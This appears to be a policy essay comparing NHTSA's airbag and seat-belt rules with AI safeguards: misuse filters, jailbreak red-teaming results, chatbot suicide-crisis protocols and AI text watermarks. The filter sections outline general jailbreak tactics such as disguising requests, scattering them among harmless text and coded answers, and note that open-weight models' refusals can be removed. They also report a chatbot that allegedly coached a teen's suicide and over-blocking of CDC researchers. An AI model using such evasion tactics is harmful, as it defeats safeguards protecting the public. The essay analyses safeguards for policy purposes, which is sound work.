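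The court also told NHTSA to reconsider how the standard applied to convertibles and sports cars. A soft-top car could hardly keep a dummy inside during the rollover test, and Congress had not meant safety standards to eliminate popular types of car.

The faults in the dummy took eight months to fix, but airbags did not become compulsory for more than another twenty years. NHTSA told Senator Warren Magnuson in a letter that the dummy was its main focus after the ruling. *Safety Sells* (Albaum, 2005), a history of airbag regulation supported by IIHS, reports that in April 1973 the agency proposed a dummy developed by General Motors and a specialist laboratory, and adopted it that August.

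### The seat-belt interlock

NHTSA had allowed carmakers to use an ignition interlock until the airbag deadline. The interlock was a response to low seat belt use, which milder measures had done little to raise. IIHS observed drivers of 5,600 cars from the 1972 model year, about half of which had a buzzer and a flashing light for unfastened belts. Drivers wore belts in 18 percent of the cars with the warning and 16 percent of the cars without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

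The interlock requirement was very well drafted. It specified a simple device, and anyone could test it by trying to start the car with the belt undone. It failed because drivers couldn't override it when they had a reason not to buckle up or simply didn't want to. When Congress banned the unpopular requirement in 1974, it also limited NHTSA's freedom to write other rules. It stopped the agency from requiring a continuous buzzer and gave itself the power to veto future rules on automatic restraints.

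The Australian state of Victoria regulated people instead of cars, making seat belt use compulsory at the start of the 1970s. Belt use rose to 75 percent in its cities. Albaum reports that vehicle occupant deaths fell by 24 percent in metropolitan areas and 13 percent in rural ones over the first nine months, compared with the same period a year earlier.

### Repeal, the Supreme Court and the 1991 statute

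In June 1976 the Secretary of Transportation, William Coleman, called a public hearing on the future of restraints (Department of Transportation, 1976). He concluded that airbags were feasible but feared that the public would reject them as it had the interlock, so he arranged a trial with carmakers instead of mandating airbags. The next Secretary, Brock Adams, reversed that decision in 1977 and required automatic restraints in all new cars by the 1984 model year. Carmakers could choose between airbags and seat belts that fastened themselves.

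This choice nearly ended the standard. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), NHTSA had expected airbags in about 60 percent of new cars. By 1981 carmakers planned to put automatic belts in about 99 percent, and people could detach most of these belts and leave them detached. The Reagan administration had promised to cut regulation, and in October 1981 NHTSA repealed the requirement because it could no longer predict that people would use the belts.

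The Supreme Court ruled that NHTSA had not justified the repeal. All nine justices agreed that if detachable belts were the problem, the agency should have considered requiring airbags instead. Five of them also thought NHTSA had dismissed the benefits of detachable belts too quickly, since a belt that fastens itself stays on unless someone decides to remove it. After this ruling, a regulator must justify repealing a safety rule as carefully as issuing one.

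In 1984 a later Secretary, Elizabeth Dole, restored the requirement as a compromise. According to the Department of Justice, it would phase in over four years from September 1986. It would lapse if states with two-thirds of the population passed adequate seat-belt laws by April 1989. Many states passed seat-belt laws, but too few met the federal conditions, so the requirement stood.

Carmakers could still choose between airbags and automatic belts, and the choice turned out to matter a great deal. In 1992 NHTSA compared driver deaths with what it would have expected from ordinary belts at the low rate of use in 1983. Albaum gives these results:

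| Restraint | Reduction in driver deaths |
|---|---|
| Airbag with ordinary belts | 23% |
| Motorised shoulder belt, not detachable | 16% |
| Motorised lap and shoulder belt, detachable | 10% |
| Non-motorised shoulder belt | 8% (not significant) |
| Motorised shoulder belt, detachable | 7% (not significant) |

By 1991 more drivers were buckling up, which alone would have cut deaths by about 10 percent in cars with ordinary belts, so the three weakest automatic belts were no improvement on the belts they replaced. All three could pass the crash test because a technician makes sure the belt is around the dummy, but on the road drivers could unhook the detachable ones.

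Buyers preferred airbags, and carmakers were already switching to them by 1991. That year Congress passed a law requiring airbags for the driver and front passenger in all new cars from September 1997 and in light trucks a year later. The law turned a performance requirement, originally conceived with airbags in mind, into an equipment requirement.

### Forecasts and results

In 1977 NHTSA estimated that automatic restraints could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year, a figure the U.S. Supreme Court repeated in its ruling. The agency estimates that frontal airbags saved 2,790 lives in 2017, when nearly every car on the road had them.

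The two numbers are not directly comparable, because the forecast covered automatic belts as well as airbags and assumed that few people would wear ordinary belts. The record before the Sixth Circuit included a projection that neither devices nor laws would raise belt use above 60 percent. By 2016 belt use had reached about 90 percent, and NHTSA credits belts with saving almost 15,000 lives in 2017. The carmakers had argued in 1972 that the agency should concentrate on getting people to wear belts, and judging by these figures, they were largely right. But the airbag dispute helped raise belt use, because the 1984 compromise gave carmakers a strong reason to lobby for belt laws.

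Airbags also saved fewer people than early studies suggested, so higher belt use explains only part of the gap. IIHS estimated in 1991 that airbags reduced driver deaths in all crashes by 19 percent, and in 1993 it put the reduction at 16 percent. In the 1991 study, deaths in frontal crashes fell by 50 percent in large cars but only 14 percent in small ones.

NHTSA's 1994 estimates were lower still. One method gave an 8 percent reduction in driver deaths and another gave 12 percent, for an average of 10. The agency reported a total reduction of 23 percent because it again compared airbag cars with cars whose ordinary belts were used at the 1983 rate. Higher belt use had by then reduced deaths by 14 percent on its own. Together, the two effects leave 0.86 × 0.90, or about 77 percent, of the original deaths, so more than half of the reported reduction came from higher belt use.

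When NHTSA made its forecast, there was little field evidence to correct it. General Motors had planned to build a million airbag cars for the 1975 model year, but sold only about 10,000 in total before it dropped the option. In 1973, four of its engineers reviewed 706 fatal crashes and judged that airbags alone would have saved 18 percent of the victims, compared with 31 percent for lap and shoulder belts. An actuary at the insurer Allstate objected that the method was unproven and the sample biased. Even so, the engineers' estimate for airbags was fairly close to what researchers later measured.

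Thompson, Segui-Gomez and Graham (2002), in *Validating Benefit and Cost Estimates*, checked the forecast behind the 1984 rule. The 1984 benefit model became invalid when they put 1997 values into it. They then ran the 1984 inputs through a 1997 model based on real crashes and the cost of dismantled airbags. Airbags turned out to be less cost-effective than the 1984 inputs implied. The failure of the original model is the more troubling result, because updating the numbers alone could not have repaired the forecast.

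Airbags' effect on injuries is less clear than their effect on deaths. A chapter published by Science Serving Society argues that even after ten million deployments, nobody knew with confidence whether airbags raised or lowered the risk of injuries at each level of severity. Researchers at the insurer State Farm reported in 1994 that in severe collisions, drivers with airbags were 35 percent less likely to suffer moderate or serious injuries. But drivers with airbags were somewhat more likely to have some injury, mostly scrapes and bruises.

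### How the test made airbags dangerous

NHTSA required carmakers to protect an unbelted dummy the size of an average man in a 30 mph crash into a barrier. This was reasonable in the 1970s because most people did not wear seat belts. But the requirement determined how fast an airbag had to inflate.

A car that hits a wall at 30 mph stops in about a tenth of a second, while an unbelted dummy keeps moving. If the car slows at a constant rate, the dummy will have moved about 17 centimetres towards the dashboard after 0.05 seconds and 33 centimetres after 0.07 seconds. In that time the sensors have to detect the crash and the bag has to fill. A belt would hold the dummy back and give the bag time to inflate more gently.

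A bag that inflates this quickly can kill someone who is already up against it. An unbelted child may slide forward when the driver brakes before a crash. A baby in a rear-facing seat has its head close to the dashboard, and a short driver sits close to the steering wheel. The compliance test represented none of these people, so a carmaker could make the bag more dangerous to them without getting a worse test result.

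Engineers had known about the danger to children since the early 1970s. In 1972 the Sixth Circuit listed people sitting out of position among the problems that developers had solved or were working on, and a federal committee said much the same that year. Albaum writes that carmakers raised the danger to unrestrained children more than once, then withdrew the objection, saying solutions existed. Without a test for this danger, the regulator couldn't check whether those solutions worked.

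The warnings resumed as airbags spread. In 1992 the carmakers' association asked NHTSA to require a label saying that an airbag could seriously injure or kill someone close to the steering wheel. IIHS opposed the request, partly because sitting close to the wheel is dangerous in any crash. It also thought the association had not shown a safety need.

By June 1998 NHTSA had attributed 105 deaths to airbags, most of them in low-speed crashes:

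| Killed by airbags | Number | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 40 | 30 were women, of whom 12 were 5 feet 2 inches or shorter; 22 drivers appeared to be unbelted |
| Children | 48 | 40 appeared to be unrestrained |
| Infants | 13 | 10 were in rear-facing seats and 2 on an adult's lap |
| Adult passengers | 4 | |

About 75 million vehicles had a driver airbag by then, so these deaths were rare, and airbags saved many more people than they killed. But IIHS researchers estimated in 1997 that a passenger airbag raised the risk of dying in a frontal crash by about a third for children under ten. An estimate of the average benefit across all occupants could not have shown that airbags made this group less safe.

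#### The changes of 1997 and 2000

In March 1997 NHTSA let carmakers test with unbelted dummies by mounting the car on a sled instead of crashing it into a wall. The sled test slowed the car more smoothly and over a longer time than a crash did. This gave the airbag more time to inflate, so carmakers could use less powerful inflators, and most did so within a model year or two. Later that year NHTSA let people at particular risk from airbags have a switch fitted to turn them off.

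The sled test was a quick fix and was less realistic because nothing crashed. A 1998 statute required NHTSA to protect people of different sizes, belted and unbelted, while minimising the danger from the airbags themselves. NHTSA's 2000 rule brought back the barrier crash for unbelted dummies and added dummies representing a small woman, a six-year-old, a three-year-old and a baby. The six-year-old dummy, which NHTSA introduced in *Anthropomorphic Test Dummy; Occupant Crash Protection* (2000), resembles a real child more closely than its predecessor did. To pass, a system can either switch the airbag off when a child is in the seat or inflate it gently enough not to cause serious injury.

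The unbelted crash test now runs at up to 25 mph instead of 30, so the restraint has to absorb about 31 percent less energy. The consumer group Public Citizen wanted the higher speed back, challenged the rule in court and lost. It feared that gentler airbags would fail unbelted adults in severe crashes, but a later NHTSA evaluation found that the airbags carmakers had redesigned after 1997 protected adults about as well as the old ones.

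NHTSA counts more than 290 deaths from frontal airbags in low-speed crashes between 1990 and 2008, almost 90 percent of them in vehicles built before the 1998 model year. Part of the difference between older and newer vehicles arose because the older ones were on the road longer and because parents learned to put children in the back seat. But the agency's evaluation also found that the redesigned airbags were much less dangerous to children, so the change in the test accounts for a good share of the difference.

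### What each choice risks

A rule that names the required equipment may shut out something better. Two parts suppliers, BorgWarner and Delphi, told NHTSA that steering, suspension or drivetrain systems might one day keep a car stable as effectively as brakes do. NHTSA conceded that its definition could hold back such systems, but neither company had data showing that they worked, and thousands of lives a year depended on the brake-based system, which did work. The agency reduced the risk by rewording the definition to cover braking by an electric motor as well as by friction brakes. Anyone with evidence for a different design can petition to change the rule.

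Specifying only a result lets engineers choose how to achieve it, but they will design for whatever the test measures. Carmakers could produce a dangerous airbag while meeting NHTSA's requirement exactly as written. Adding more dummies and more kinds of crash helps, but it makes the test longer and more expensive, and it helps only the people whom somebody thought to include.

Letting companies choose among several devices encourages them to pick the cheapest, as they did with detachable seat belts. This choice is harmless if the test measures how well a device works in everyday use, but a crash test cannot measure whether drivers will leave a belt connected. When no good test exists and the product already works, a regulator can reasonably require documents instead of results as a temporary measure, though it must then rely on the manufacturer's account.

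The drafter also has to decide how much control to leave with the user. The interlock gave drivers no control and lasted about a year. The stability-control switch lets drivers turn the system off, and the automatic reset limits how long they go without protection if they forget to turn it back on.

NHTSA was right to specify the equipment in its stability-control rule, because its crash data measured the effect of that equipment and could not show whether another design would work as well. It had no comparable data for airbags in the 1970s, so a performance requirement was more defensible. But with a performance requirement, NHTSA needed to test for the known danger to children before airbags became common, and it did so only after airbags had killed dozens of children.

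## Filters for dangerous requests and safeguards for users in crisis

A misuse filter is the AI safeguard most like a part fitted to a car. It is separate from the model that answers users, so a developer can add it to a finished model, switch it on and off, and measure the difference. The notice that points a suicidal chatbot user to a helpline is a similar add-on. People have spent thousands of hours trying to get past filters, but nobody has counted the weapons attacks that filters should prevent. Coroners count suicides, but the figures that companies publish do not show whether helpline notices prevent any.

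### How a misuse filter works

Developers train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, but users can often get around that training with a jailbreak, a way of phrasing or staging a request so that the model complies. Universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly every question in a field, are the most worrying because someone trying to make a weapon needs correct answers to many questions in a row, and a novice can't tell which answers are wrong.

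*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, built against such attacks. Its engineers first write a "constitution", a set of plain-English rules about what to block and allow. The chemical-weapons version lists buying restricted chemicals as a harmful topic and high-school chemistry as a harmless one. A language model without safety training then writes questions and answers on both kinds of topic. Software translates and rewords these examples and wraps some in known jailbreaks, so that the filter learns to recognise disguised dangerous requests.

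The engineers use the examples to train two classifiers, which are language models. One checks the user's request, and the other checks the answer while the chatbot is writing it. After each word or fragment of a word, the second classifier estimates how likely the whole answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system cuts the answer off. A lower threshold catches more attacks but blocks more innocent users. When a new danger appears, the engineers can change the rules and generate new examples.

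### Anthropic's tests

Anthropic invited 405 people to try to break a prototype filter, and about 183 took an active part. It offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90 percent confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417) and submitted 113 reports. No report answered all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives. But the prototype also refused about 44 percent of the traffic on Claude's website, which would have made it useless as a product.

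Sharma and colleagues then built a more usable filter, covering only chemical weapons, and tested it with automated attacks. The model blocked 95 percent of attacks of kinds not included in the training data, compared with 14 percent without the filter. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the filter raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. It increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7 percent. The low refusal rate was therefore measured on a different filter from the one that people attacked for thousands of hours.

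*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports human attacks on a filter that also uses little enough computing power to be practical. Attackers could get past the older design by scattering a dangerous request among harmless material, or by getting the model to answer in coded language that looked innocent by itself. The new filter judges each answer together with the request that led to it.

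It also saves computation by working in two stages. The first is a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the model already calculates as it writes, so it adds almost no computation. The probe sends about 5.5 percent of traffic to a slower and more accurate classifier, and the system combines the two scores. Engineers can make the probe very sensitive because a false positive leads only to a second check.

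| | Prototype | Usable filter | Production filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons covered | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | Chemical | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear |
| Attack testing | Over 3,000 hours by people | Automated | 1,736 hours by people |
| Refusals | About 44% of traffic | 0.38 points more than without it | 0.05% of traffic |

In about 198,000 attempts to get past the production filter, attackers found one serious weakness, after 30 hours of work, and no universal jailbreak. The filter needs 3.5 percent as much computing as the previous generation. If that generation added about 24 percent to the cost of running a model, as the first usable filter did, the new one adds less than 1 percent.

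Two of the improvements are less certain than they look. Refusals fell from 0.38 to 0.05 percent of traffic, but the older design refused only 0.073 percent after Cunningham and colleagues reset its thresholds, so most of the fall probably came from the settings rather than the new design. Testers also found only one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts on the new design, compared with 13 in 695,000 on the older one. At the older design's rate, they would have found three or four in 198,000 attempts on average, but one or none about 12 percent of the time. The new design is probably harder to break, but the difference could be due to chance.

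### False positives when danger is rare

Even a very accurate filter will mostly flag harmless requests if dangerous ones are rare enough. Suppose that one request in 100,000 is dangerous, and that a filter catches 95 percent of dangerous requests and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of harmless ones. Out of ten million requests, 100 would be dangerous, and the filter would catch 95 of them. It would also flag about 10,000 harmless requests, so fewer than one in 100 flagged requests would be dangerous.

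The general formula uses b for the share of requests that are dangerous, s for the share of those that the filter catches, and f for the share of harmless requests that it flags:

share of flags that are right = (b × s) ÷ (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

Catching every dangerous request would add five correct flags. Halving the false-positive rate would remove 5,000 wrong ones but still leave more than 50 wrong flags for each right one. For half the flags to be right, the filter could wrongly flag only about one harmless request in 105,000. These figures assume that one request in 100,000 is dangerous, but nobody knows the real share.

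The harm from 10,000 wrong flags depends on how the developer responds to them. If the model only declines to answer, one user in a thousand has to rephrase a question or look elsewhere. If the developer suspends accounts or calls the police, it will wrongly accuse about a hundred people for every real threat it finds. A law that requires a filter should also cover how the developer responds to flags.

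Wrongly flagged requests also come mostly from particular groups of people. Sharma and colleagues found that their filter increased refusals more noticeably on chemistry questions than on everyday ones. The Next Web reports that Claude's restrictions blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) working with information about pathogens during a hantavirus outbreak. One brief press report can't show how often this happens. But a refusal rate averaged over all traffic could hide a serious problem for a few thousand biologists, much as the average benefit of airbags hid the danger to children.

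### An adversary who adapts

A filter, unlike stability control, faces attackers who change their methods in response to it. An attacker with a 5 percent chance of success on each attempt would have a better than even chance of getting through at least once in 14 attempts, if the attempts were independent.

One successful attempt may not help an attacker much, however, because a weapons project has many steps. Sharma and colleagues give a simplified model in which an attacker has a 60 percent chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. The chance of getting detailed answers at all of ten steps is then 0.6 to the tenth power, or 0.6 percent. This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, but with a universal jailbreak they would not be, because a method that works on the first step will probably work on the tenth. Testers therefore concentrate on how long it takes to find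 a universal jailbreak.

The best outside measurements are in the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the AI Security Institute, a British government body. The institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, but finding them was taking longer. It compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests related to biological weapons. An expert needed 10 minutes to get past the first system's safeguards, using a publicly known weakness. The second system took more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, and the expert had to invent a new method. The institute expects a novice to need far longer.

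Biology is one of the best-defended subjects. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who leads the institute's team of testers, put the time an expert needs to get past safeguards at about 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful requests. The gap may since have narrowed for hacking. The same team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from what was then the newest version of ChatGPT, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

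Hours of expert work may also become a less useful measure, because software can do more of the search for jailbreaks. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that experts outside their paid programme, also using automated tools, found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version of their filter.

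Seven hours would not deter a well-funded group much. It probably stops many casual attackers, and a long series of blocked attempts gives the developer a chance to notice the rest. But nobody knows how many attacks filters have prevented. NHTSA had a national census of fatal crashes, while no similar record exists of people who tried to build a weapon with a chatbot's help and gave up. The evidence for filters is therefore good but unconfirmed in the field, as it was for anti-lock brakes after the track tests in Ohio.

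### Readiness and testing

Some developers' safeguards are much harder to break than others'. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports a test in which FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, ran the same automated attacks on four leading models and estimated what an attacker would spend to find a universal jailbreak for each. Grok 4.5 cost $58 to break across every subject tested and $24 for hacking alone, while Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

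These prices are for an attacker with little skill who uses FAR.AI's software. For some models, an expert found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. Still, the gap between the best and worst models is so large that better estimates are unlikely to eliminate it.

The gap seems to come from effort, not a technical barrier. The AI Security Institute found that a model's general ability explained only about 10 percent of the variation in how well it resisted attacks. The method behind Anthropic's filter is public, at least in outline, and OpenAI uses a two-stage filter for biology. FAR.AI has proposed a minimum standard consisting only of defences that some developers already use, so a law based on it would not require new technology. In this respect, filters are closer to stability control in 2007 than to automatic emergency braking today, because at least two companies already sell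 products that would probably pass.

Testing compliance is harder. The Sixth Circuit rejected the airbag standard because two dummies could give different readings, and tests of filters have the same problem in several forms:

- Testers do not agree on what counts as a universal jailbreak. For FAR.AI it has to work on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. Anthropic's contest for the prototype required answers to all ten questions, with at least half the usual detail.
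- The choice of questions matters. In that contest, more than 30 reports had a good answer to the easiest question and only four had one to the hardest.
- Scoring is unreliable. Sharma and colleagues found that the most successful contestants had mainly exploited the grading, with vague questions and long, padded answers that earned points without being much use to an attacker.
- A published test invites developers to train their filters on it. FAR.AI keeps some of its attacks secret for this reason or a similar one, but a secret test would be hard to reconcile with a law that requires objective standards.

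An automated test with fixed questions would solve the first two problems but make the last one worse. A regulator could run it as a minimum and then have experts attack the safeguards for a period, though the results would vary with the experts. They would also need a great deal of access. OpenAI gave the British institute unreleased prototypes, versions of its models with some protections removed, its internal policies on biological misuse and the reasoning of its monitoring models. It also switched off individual defences so that testers could examine the others. OpenAI offered this access voluntarily, but a regulator enforcing a mandate would need legal powers to obtain it from unwilling companies.

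### Models that anyone can download

A rule requiring a filter can bind only a company that runs the model on its own computers. Some developers instead publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, so anyone can run a copy. According to the AI Security Institute, these open-weight models are hard to protect because users can leave out the filter, cheap additional training removes the model's own refusals, and when someone discovers a new jailbreak, the developer cannot fix copies already downloaded. Davies estimates that open-weight models are about 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

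Requiring developers to include a filter with a downloadable model would achieve very little, because the people it is meant to stop are the most likely to remove it. Car owners can disable stability control too, but most have no reason to. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data might work better, because the model would never learn it. The institute reports early evidence that this can remove harmful abilities while keeping useful ones, but it isn't clear how precisely developers can do it.

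Filters on the leading closed models can still give governments time to strengthen other defences. The cost of building a model with a given ability has fallen quickly, so an ability that only a few companies can offer today will later be available to many others, some of whom will offer it without safeguards. The institute calls the period before that happens an "adaptation buffer". The case for a filter mandate depends partly on whether governments use that time.

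### Chatbots and users in crisis

Suicide is the third leading cause of death among people aged 15 to 29, according to the World Health Organization. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, cites this finding along with data suggesting that up to one in eight American adolescents uses chatbots for mental health support.

For some people, a chatbot may be the only confidant. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who told the chatbot about her suicidal thoughts but did not tell her therapist, her parents or her best friend. A case like this shows that a safeguard in a chatbot could reach someone who hides suicidal thoughts from the people around them. Neither such a case nor a simple count of deaths in which a chatbot played some part can show whether the chatbot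 raised or lowered the risk.

OpenAI has published the best figures on how common these conversations are. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15 percent of users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, or 150,000 people for every 100 million weekly users.

At that rate, false positives are a much smaller problem than for weapons. Suppose the filter in the earlier example looked for these signs and checked each user once a week. Among a million users, it would correctly flag 1,425 of the 1,500 who showed signs and wrongly flag about 1,000 others. About 59 percent of its flags would be right, compared with less than 1 percent for weapons, even though the filter is equally accurate in both cases.

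But finding people who talk about suicide is much easier than predicting who will attempt it. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, a founder of the first suicide prevention centre, who said that of every hundred people at high risk, only three or four would die by suicide over the next couple of years. The best predictor is a past attempt or past self-harm, which a chatbot usually doesn't know about.

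There is good reason to prefer a mild response when a user may be in crisis. Showing a helpline number to someone who does not need it does little harm. Calling the police can do serious harm, and some people avoid helplines because they fear being held in hospital against their will. Ending the conversation is also risky because it may leave someone alone at the worst moment.

#### What California requires

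California was early to require such a safeguard. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since January 2026, covers "companion chatbots", meaning systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. Eichen and Leong (2026) write in *Adam's Law* that this definition probably includes some general-purpose chatbots as well as apps sold as companions.

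Operators may not let a companion chatbot talk to users unless they have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include a notice that refers users to a crisis service if they express suicidal thoughts, and operators must publish the protocol's details online. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many referral notices they have issued and describe their protocols.

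The law mostly requires operators to follow certain processes. The only equipment it requires is the notice, and it sets no minimum for how reliably the notice must appear. Operators must use "evidence-based methods" to measure suicidal thoughts, but the law does not define that term. One clause asks operators to report on protocols that "prohibit" chatbot responses about suicidal ideation. Taken literally, this clause would favour a chatbot that shuts the conversation down, which Saltz and Leibowicz warn against.

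A published protocol can reveal little. Anthropic's describes automated systems that check for signs of distress, a banner that then offers local crisis services, and regular reviews of the company's methods, but it gives no figures for how many users the systems miss or how many contact a service.

California has since added stricter rules for children through Senate Bill 1119, known as Adam's Law, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2026. Associated Press' *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media, AI Chatbot Risks* (2026) reports that Adam Raine died by suicide in 2025 after a chatbot had "coached" him. The bill's text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), leaves the general suicide protocol in place. From July 2027, an operator that allows children must also assess the risks before releasing a chatbot. If the operator finds a credible and imminent threat of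 suicide, it must notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line.

Deciding whether a threat is credible and imminent requires a kind of prediction that clinicians make poorly. The law reduces the harm from mistakes by letting operators notify a crisis line instead of a parent, and by forbidding notifications that could put the child in serious danger.

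#### What the published tests measure

OpenAI reports that a 2025 update made answers that fell short of its standards an estimated 65 percent less common in conversations about suicide and self-harm. On a test of more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations, the share of unacceptable answers fell from 23 to 9 percent. That 61 percent reduction is close to the estimate from real use, but OpenAI wrote the standards, built the test and graded the results.

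Anthropic published similar figures in December 2025. When a single message showed clear risk, its models at the time responded appropriately in about 99 percent of cases, and they refused fewer than one in 1,000 harmless requests. In longer conversations, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86 percent of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 78 percent, up from 56 percent for an earlier model. A person in crisis is more likely to have a long conversation than to send one unmistakable message, so a regulator who tested only single messages would overestimate how well the safeguards work.

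Independent tests are less encouraging. *What AI chatbots get wrong in a crisis* (Moen, 2026), which reviews published studies and appears on an app maker's website, reports that none of 29 mental-health chatbots met a full standard for responding to a crisis. In another test, a consumer health chatbot showed its crisis banner in only 4 of 14 cases involving suicidal thoughts. With so few cases, the 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from about 8 to 58 percent, but even 58 percent would be poor for a safeguard that only has to display a phone number.

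Experts also disagree about what a good answer is. When OpenAI asked clinicians to judge whether responses were acceptable, the clinicians agreed with each other 71 to 77 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for coin tosses. A regulator's expert and a company's expert could therefore reach opposite verdicts on about a quarter of answers. Checking whether a notice appeared is much easier, so the notice is the most practical part of the safeguard to require.

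#### The missing outcome data

None of these tests shows whether anyone was safer. People can ignore a banner, as drivers in NHTSA's experiments mostly ignored warnings from reversing sensors. To judge whether banners work, a regulator would need to know how many people contact a crisis service after seeing one, and whether seeing one makes people less likely to harm themselves later.

California's annual reports under Senate Bill 243 will count crisis referral notices, but that number could rise because detection improved, more people used chatbots, more users were in distress or the system flagged more people by mistake. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, an earlier draft of the bill also required operators to report how often suicidal ideation came up and whether the user or the chatbot raised it, and to undergo regular outside audits. The final law has neither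 requirement. Adam's Law brings back audits for chatbots that children use, with the first due by January 2029, although companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. If operators learn that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with a chatbot, they must also keep records of those conversations for at least three years after learning of it.

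Those records will help investigators study individual cases, but they will not show how often a safeguard succeeded. NHTSA could measure the effect of stability control because carmakers introduced it on different models in different years. Chatbot companies could create a similar comparison by introducing an improved notice in some regions before others and publishing how many users in each contacted a crisis service. This trial would show whether the notice leads people to help, though not whether it prevents deaths, which are too rare to measure in a short trial. California could have required the trial along with the notice, at little extra cost to companies that already test most product changes this way.

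## Marks that identify AI-made content

China, the European Union and California all require companies to mark AI-made content so that people can recognise fake photographs, cloned voices and machine-written text. Lawmakers imposed these duties early, without a count of how many people such content deceives or field evidence that marks reduce that number. The technology for marking text was also new. In 2024, when the EU adopted its rule, Google began watermarking text from its Gemini chatbot, while OpenAI explained why it had decided not to release a text watermark it had built.

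### Signed metadata and watermarks

Signed metadata is a note stored in a file alongside the picture or sound. When Claude produces an image, Anthropic attaches a note recording that Claude made or processed it, according to the company's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026). The note follows C2PA, an open standard that camera makers and photo-editing software also use. Anthropic signs the note with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If someone alters the file, the signature no longer matches. False alarms are therefore very unlikely unless someone steals the key.

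OpenAI warns, however, that uploading, converting, resizing or taking a screenshot of a file can remove or break its metadata. A watermark is harder to lose because it is part of the content, as a pattern in the pixels or sound that software can detect but people do not notice. It usually carries less information than metadata. OpenAI's images have both C2PA metadata and SynthID, a watermark from Google DeepMind.

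Text loses any metadata as soon as someone copies and pastes it, so a text watermark has to be in the choice of words.

### How a text watermark works

In *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues proposed a way to watermark the text a language model writes. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each choice it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. The watermarking software uses a secret key and the preceding text to split the vocabulary at random into a green half and a red half, with a new split for each choice. It makes the green tokens slightly more likely and then lets the model choose as usual.

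If the green half starts with 50 percent of the probability, multiplying its odds by 1.86 raises its share to 65 percent. A 200-token passage will then contain about 130 green tokens. A reader won't notice the difference, but a detector with the key can recreate every split and count the green tokens.

Text without the watermark should be about half green, just as a fair coin lands heads about half the time. For T tokens, the expected number of green ones is T/2, and the standard deviation, which measures how much the number varies by chance, is √(T/4). If G is the number of green tokens the detector finds, its score is:

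z = (G − T/2) / √(T/4)

For 130 green tokens out of 200, z is 30 divided by √50, or 4.24. Under the usual bell-curve approximation, a score this high occurs by chance about once in 90,000 passages.

A false alarm is rare for a single passage, but a platform that checked 100 million human-written passages a day would wrongly flag about 1,100 of them. The approximation also slightly understates the rate. An exact calculation that treats each token as a coin toss gives one in 75,000, or about 1,300 false alarms a day. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) similarly states that detectors based on the z-score produce more false positives in practice than expected.

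Researchers often test detectors at a much lower threshold, which wrongly flags 1 percent of unmarked passages. The detector then flags any 200-token passage with at least 117 green tokens, and the platform would wrongly flag a million passages a day.

#### Watermarks that leave the odds alone

Favouring green tokens changes the model's writing slightly. Google and Anthropic use SynthID-Text, which can avoid this. It draws several candidate tokens using the model's normal probabilities, then chooses one through a knockout tournament in which numbers generated from the secret key decide each match.

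Li Xiang, who helped develop OpenAI's textGrain watermark, explained the idea to a Chinese science newspaper (樊 (2026), in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*). Suppose a model is equally likely to call the weather warm or cold. Half of the possible keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70 percent, and the other half lower it to 30 percent. Averaged over all the keys, both words are still equally likely. But a detector with the right key can identify which word that key favours, and over hundreds of such choices the pattern becomes clear.

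With a single fixed key, these methods make a model's answers to the same question more alike, so developers vary the randomness in other ways. All text watermarks also need places where several tokens would be good choices. After "2 + 2 =" there is only one good token, so that choice can't carry a watermark.

### How well detection works

Published detection rates vary widely. OpenAI reports that its detector found the watermark in about 80 percent of 200-token psychology passages (roughly 150 words) and about 95 percent of passages twice as long. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that detection was substantially worse for mathematics. The French developer Mistral announced a new method in *Keyrings and TextOrca* on 2 December 2026 and reports higher detection rates at a stricter threshold.

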